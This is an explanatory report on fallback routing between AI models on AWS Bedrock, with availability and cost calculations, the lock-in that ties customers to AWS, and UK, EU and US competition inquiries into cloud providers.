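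A fallback is a second model that takes over a request when the first is unavailable. In *When the model goes dark*, the consultancy Cloudar recommends writing a separate adapter for each family of models. The agent works in one internal format, which each adapter translates for its supplier. If the program receives a model name it doesn't recognise, it should stop with an error, because a fallback is safe only if the company has built and tested it beforehand.

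Cloudar's method handles only the format of requests. The customer still has to check how its own prompts and tools work with the replacement model, and it is much better to do this before the original model is withdrawn.

### A model is overloaded

Overload is a more ordinary problem than withdrawal. In October 2026 AWS added automatic fallback to AgentCore Gateway, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* describes as a single entry point for agents to reach tools, models and other agents. AgentCore Gateway is separate from Bedrock Gateway, the budgeting tool AWS announced in December.

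Suppose the phone company wants its assistant to use Claude Sonnet 5 and fall back to GPT-6 Astra. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describe a process that would work like this:

1. The assistant sends its request to the gateway and names Claude.
2. The gateway finds the company's rule for that model, which contains an ordered list of destinations.
3. It sends the request to Claude.
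4. If Claude's service is limiting the company's requests, has run out of capacity or can't be reached, the gateway sends the request to Astra.

The assistant sends one request and receives one response, even if the gateway tries several destinations, according to AiSeek's *AgentCore Gateway adds InvokeModel support and fallback routing* (2026). A "circuit breaker", which is on by default, skips destinations where requests are already failing. Without it, every caller would wait for Claude to fail before reaching Astra.

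The company chooses which failures trigger a switch. AWS's *Add rules to a gateway* sets these limits:

- A gateway can have up to 20 rules.
- Each fallback list can have one or two alternatives after the main destination.
- A rule can name up to ten status codes, the numbers that servers return to explain a failure, and up to three types of error.
- The gateway can wait between 50 milliseconds and 15 minutes for the first part of an answer before it gives up on a destination.

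If the gateway waits five seconds for each destination to start answering and the first two hang, the customer waits ten seconds before the gateway tries the third. A much shorter limit may make the gateway abandon a model that is working normally on a hard question. The limit applies only to the start of an answer, so it doesn't detect a model that starts promptly and then stalls.

#### What fallback can't fix

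Fallback doesn't catch wrong answers. If Claude misreads a bill but replies promptly, the gateway won't try Astra. Catching the mistake would require a checker, as in a cascade.

The second model may also be short of capacity, because many companies could switch to it at once when a popular model fails. The phone company's own allowance might be too small too. AWS counts each token of Astra's output as ten, so 1,000 answers a minute, each 400 tokens long, would need an allowance of 4 million tokens a minute on `bedrock-runtime`. An account that has only tested Astra may not have that much.

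The phone company could also fall back to the same model from a different seller. According to AWS, the gateway can send requests directly to OpenAI or Anthropic as well as to Bedrock. The company could list Claude on Bedrock first and Claude from Anthropic second, which would avoid most of the work of testing a new model. But it would have to let Anthropic process its customers' data, and it would still have no fallback if Anthropic withdrew the model.

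The gateway that switches between models can also fail. AWS warns customers that outside gateways, such as LiteLLM or Portkey, add another network step and another service that has to stay up. AWS's own gateway has much the same drawbacks. A company can avoid the extra service by putting the switching logic in its own program, and AWS publishes open-source code that shows how.

### A model becomes more expensive

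If OpenAI or Anthropic raises its prices, a Bedrock customer can move to the other. Whether this is worth doing depends on the size of the bill. Suppose the phone company spends $35,000 a month on its assistant and the supplier raises the price by 20%, adding $7,000 a month. If adapting and testing another model costs $60,000, and the new model costs what the old one used to, the company recovers that money in about nine months. A company with a tenth of the bill and the same switching cost would need about seven years.

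A choice of models protects large customers most directly. Smaller ones may still benefit, because a supplier that raises its list price for everybody risks losing the customers who are able to leave. A company that keeps a tested fallback has already done most of the work of switching, which makes its threat to leave more believable.

Many companies have a different cost problem. In a Cloudera survey reported by Kelly, 89% of firms had scaled back or redesigned AI projects because of cost, even though token prices were falling. Uber capped its users' AI spending after using up its AI budget early. When a bill grows because people use AI more, a second model helps only if it is cheaper and good enough for some of the work, so a spending limit is a more reliable control.

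AWS also charges for services around the models, and customers can't avoid those charges by changing models. In October 2026, AWS replaced a flat rate for AgentCore's short-term memory with separate charges for adding, retrieving and storing information. The change applied automatically, and it probably lowered some customers' bills and raised others'.

### AWS fails

Every model on Bedrock depends on AWS's network, machines and permissions system. If these fail, a customer can lose access to Claude and GPT at the same time.

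We can estimate how much this matters. Let c be the chance that AWS is down at a given moment, and let p be the chance that a particular model is unavailable while AWS is working. If the two models fail independently, the chance that neither is available is:

c + (1 − c) × p²

AWS is down a fraction c of the time, and the customer can then use neither model. In the remaining 1 − c, the customer has no working model only if both fail at once. If each model fails independently with probability p, the chance of that is p × p.

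Suppose p is 1% and c is 0.1%. These are invented figures, but they show how the risks compare:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011, or 0.11%

The table extends the calculation to other arrangements. Its last row assumes that the second cloud is as reliable as AWS and fails independently.

| Arrangement | Chance that no model is available | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| One model on AWS | 1.10% | 96 |
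| Two models on AWS | 0.11% | 9.6 |
| Three models on AWS | 0.10% | 8.8 |
| One model on AWS, another on a second cloud | 0.01% | 1.1 |

Adding a second model cuts the time without any model by about 90%. But AWS failures account for nearly 8.8 of the remaining 9.6 hours, so a third model saves less than an hour a year. The company needs a second cloud to reduce that time much further.

The estimated chance of losing both models on AWS at once is probably too low, because the models may share software and chips that can fail while the rest of AWS is working. If a tenth of each model's failures also hit the other, that chance roughly doubles to 0.21%, or about 18 hours a year.

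A second cloud helps only if the rest of the application works there too. If the phone company keeps its accounts database on AWS, a copy of the assistant on Azure could chat with customers during an AWS outage but couldn't look up their bills. Keeping a second copy of the database up to date would cost far more than adding another model.

In October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of AWS's databases disrupted services in its Northern Virginia data centres for about 15 hours, longer than the 8.8 hours of cloud failure assumed in the example for a whole year. Most AWS outages affect one Region, so running an application in two gives a customer some protection. Bedrock's `global.` option lets AWS process a model request in another Region, but it doesn't move the customer's own software or data.

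### Leaving AWS

Lock-in is the cost or difficulty of leaving a supplier once a customer has built on it. A company can be locked in to a model because it has fitted its prompts and tests to that model, or to a cloud because its data and software depend on that cloud's services. Bedrock makes it easier for a company to change models, but the company is still an AWS customer when it does.

Four things tie it to AWS:

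- **Stored data.** Cloud companies charge egress fees for moving data out. At an illustrative 9 cents per gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes once would cost $9,000, which a large company would hardly notice. Running an application across two clouds can cost more in the long run, because the company pays each time data leaves.
- **Permissions.** Another cloud has its own permission system, so security staff would have to rewrite the company's IAM rules and check them again.
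- **Agent tools.** AgentCore can store an agent's memories, manage its identity and keep a catalogue of the tools it can use. The company would need replacements for all of these.
- **Spending commitments.** If a company has promised to spend $10 million with AWS and leaves after spending $6 million, it may still owe the other $4 million. Spending on OpenAI's models counts towards these commitments, which gives customers a reason to buy GPT through AWS.

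AWS is adding to these ties. In December 2026 it introduced Context, which links a company's files and databases and records what its business terms, rules and measurements mean, according to El Español's *AWS se centra en el control de los agentes IA, la confianza* (2026). Different agents can then look up the same information, subject to the company's permissions. This could be very useful to the phone company because its agents would all work from one definition of a disputed bill, but the company would also have to rebuild these links and definitions if it moved to another cloud.

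Changing models is often easier when the tools stay the same. AWS says its agent service can use models from OpenAI and Google Gemini as well as those on Bedrock. Companies that don't choose a model get the one AWS recommends, which in November was Claude Opus 5 in most Regions. AWS can change this default, so a company that needs consistent behaviour should specify a model.

A careful company could keep most of its agent's code when it moves to another cloud. AgentCore runs agents in standard containers, which package a program with the other software it needs, and it supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. The memories, permissions and catalogue would be harder to move because they depend on AWS's own services.

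### Do Microsoft and Google offer the same choice?

Microsoft sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so backing both no longer sets AWS apart from its largest competitor. The length of AWS's model list doesn't set it apart either, since in 2025 Microsoft advertised more than 11,000 models, most of them open-weight, and Google more than 200.

Google sells Claude alongside its own Gemini models. It has also offered OpenAI's open-weight models, but OpenAI named only Azure and Bedrock as outside sources of GPT-6 Astra when it launched the model in September 2026. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft has allowed OpenAI to sell through Google since April, so Google could soon offer GPT-6 Astra too.

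Gemini is the main model that AWS doesn't sell. A customer can connect it to AWS's agent tools, but needs a key from Google. Microsoft doesn't seem to sell Gemini either. A company that wants to compare Claude, GPT and Gemini therefore has to deal with at least two suppliers, whichever cloud it prefers.

In 2023 AWS could present its range of models as an alternative to Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. Now AWS differs from Microsoft most clearly in products that customers can't easily get elsewhere, such as Amazon's Nova models and the agent service that OpenAI built with AWS. These products may be good reasons to choose AWS, but they make it harder for customers who use them to leave.

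A company that uses Claude on Bedrock can move to Google's or Microsoft's cloud and keep the same model and most of its prompts and tests, although it would still have to move its data and rebuild its permissions. It has this protection because Anthropic chose to sell Claude through all three clouds. AWS's decision to carry many models would not give the company this protection if those models were available only on AWS.

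### Where do the competition inquiries stand?

Regulators in Britain and the European Union have been studying how hard it is for customers to leave AWS and Azure. Neither Britain nor the EU had imposed new rules on AWS's cloud business by early December 2026.

#### United Kingdom

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a full investigation of cloud services in October 2023. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended in its final decision, in July 2025, that the CMA prioritise investigating whether AWS and Microsoft have "strategic market status". That status would let the CMA set rules for how they treat customers and competitors. Both companies criticised the findings, ITPro reported in *‘Misses the mark’*.

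On 31 March 2026 the CMA chose to investigate Microsoft's business software but not AWS. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, called it surprising that the CMA had not pursued the two companies' cloud services, at least for now. AWS and Microsoft had instead agreed to change their egress fees and how well their products work with other companies' products, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

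These commitments should make it easier to use AWS alongside another cloud. But Tech Policy Press describes them as non-binding, so if AWS drops them, customers will have less protection than formal rules would give.

#### European Union

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft of its preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be classed as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the power of large digital platforms. Neither cloud meets the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission relied on other evidence, including lock-in, high switching costs and the companies' long-standing lead, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). AWS has about 30% of the European market and Azure 25%, according to Commission data in TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft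 might soon be forced to significantly change the way*.

AI is part of the case. The Commission thinks that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" in how customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure keep much of the extra demand AI creates. On this view, the wide choice of models that Borno uses as a sales argument attracts customers to AWS and gives them less reason to leave.

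The Commission had planned to decide in November, according to *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, but it still hadn't announced a decision by early December. If it confirms its view, AWS will have six months to comply with rules on working with competitors' products, moving data and favouring its own products. The last could matter for Bedrock if AWS's routing software ever chooses between Amazon's models and other companies'.

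AWS has made three arguments in reply:

- European customers have more choice of cloud than ever. That is a reasonable point about companies choosing their first cloud, but much of the Commission's case concerns companies that have already built on one.
- The EU's Data Act already requires cloud companies to work with each other's services. From January 2027 it will also stop them from charging customers to switch. This will remove a cost of leaving, though often a small one compared with rebuilding software and permissions.
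- The two laws could overlap. AWS repeated this concern when reports of an imminent decision appeared, according to UA.News' *EU prepares to designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. It is hard to judge before the Commission publishes the obligations, some of which may be new.

#### United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has looked at the separate question of how cloud companies' investments affect AI developers. In January 2024 it ordered Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. FTC staff published a report a year later.

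The FTC's staff warned in its report that the partnerships could make it more expensive for developers to change clouds, limit other companies' access to computing power and skilled engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about the developers. The staff did not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the FTC doesn't seem to have since brought a case against Amazon over the partnerships.

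Some of the concerns in the FTC staff's report match what Anthropic has since told investors about the difficulty of moving its work off AWS. But the report came out more than a year before Amazon invested in OpenAI, so the staff could not examine a cloud company that owns shares in both developers and sells their competing models.
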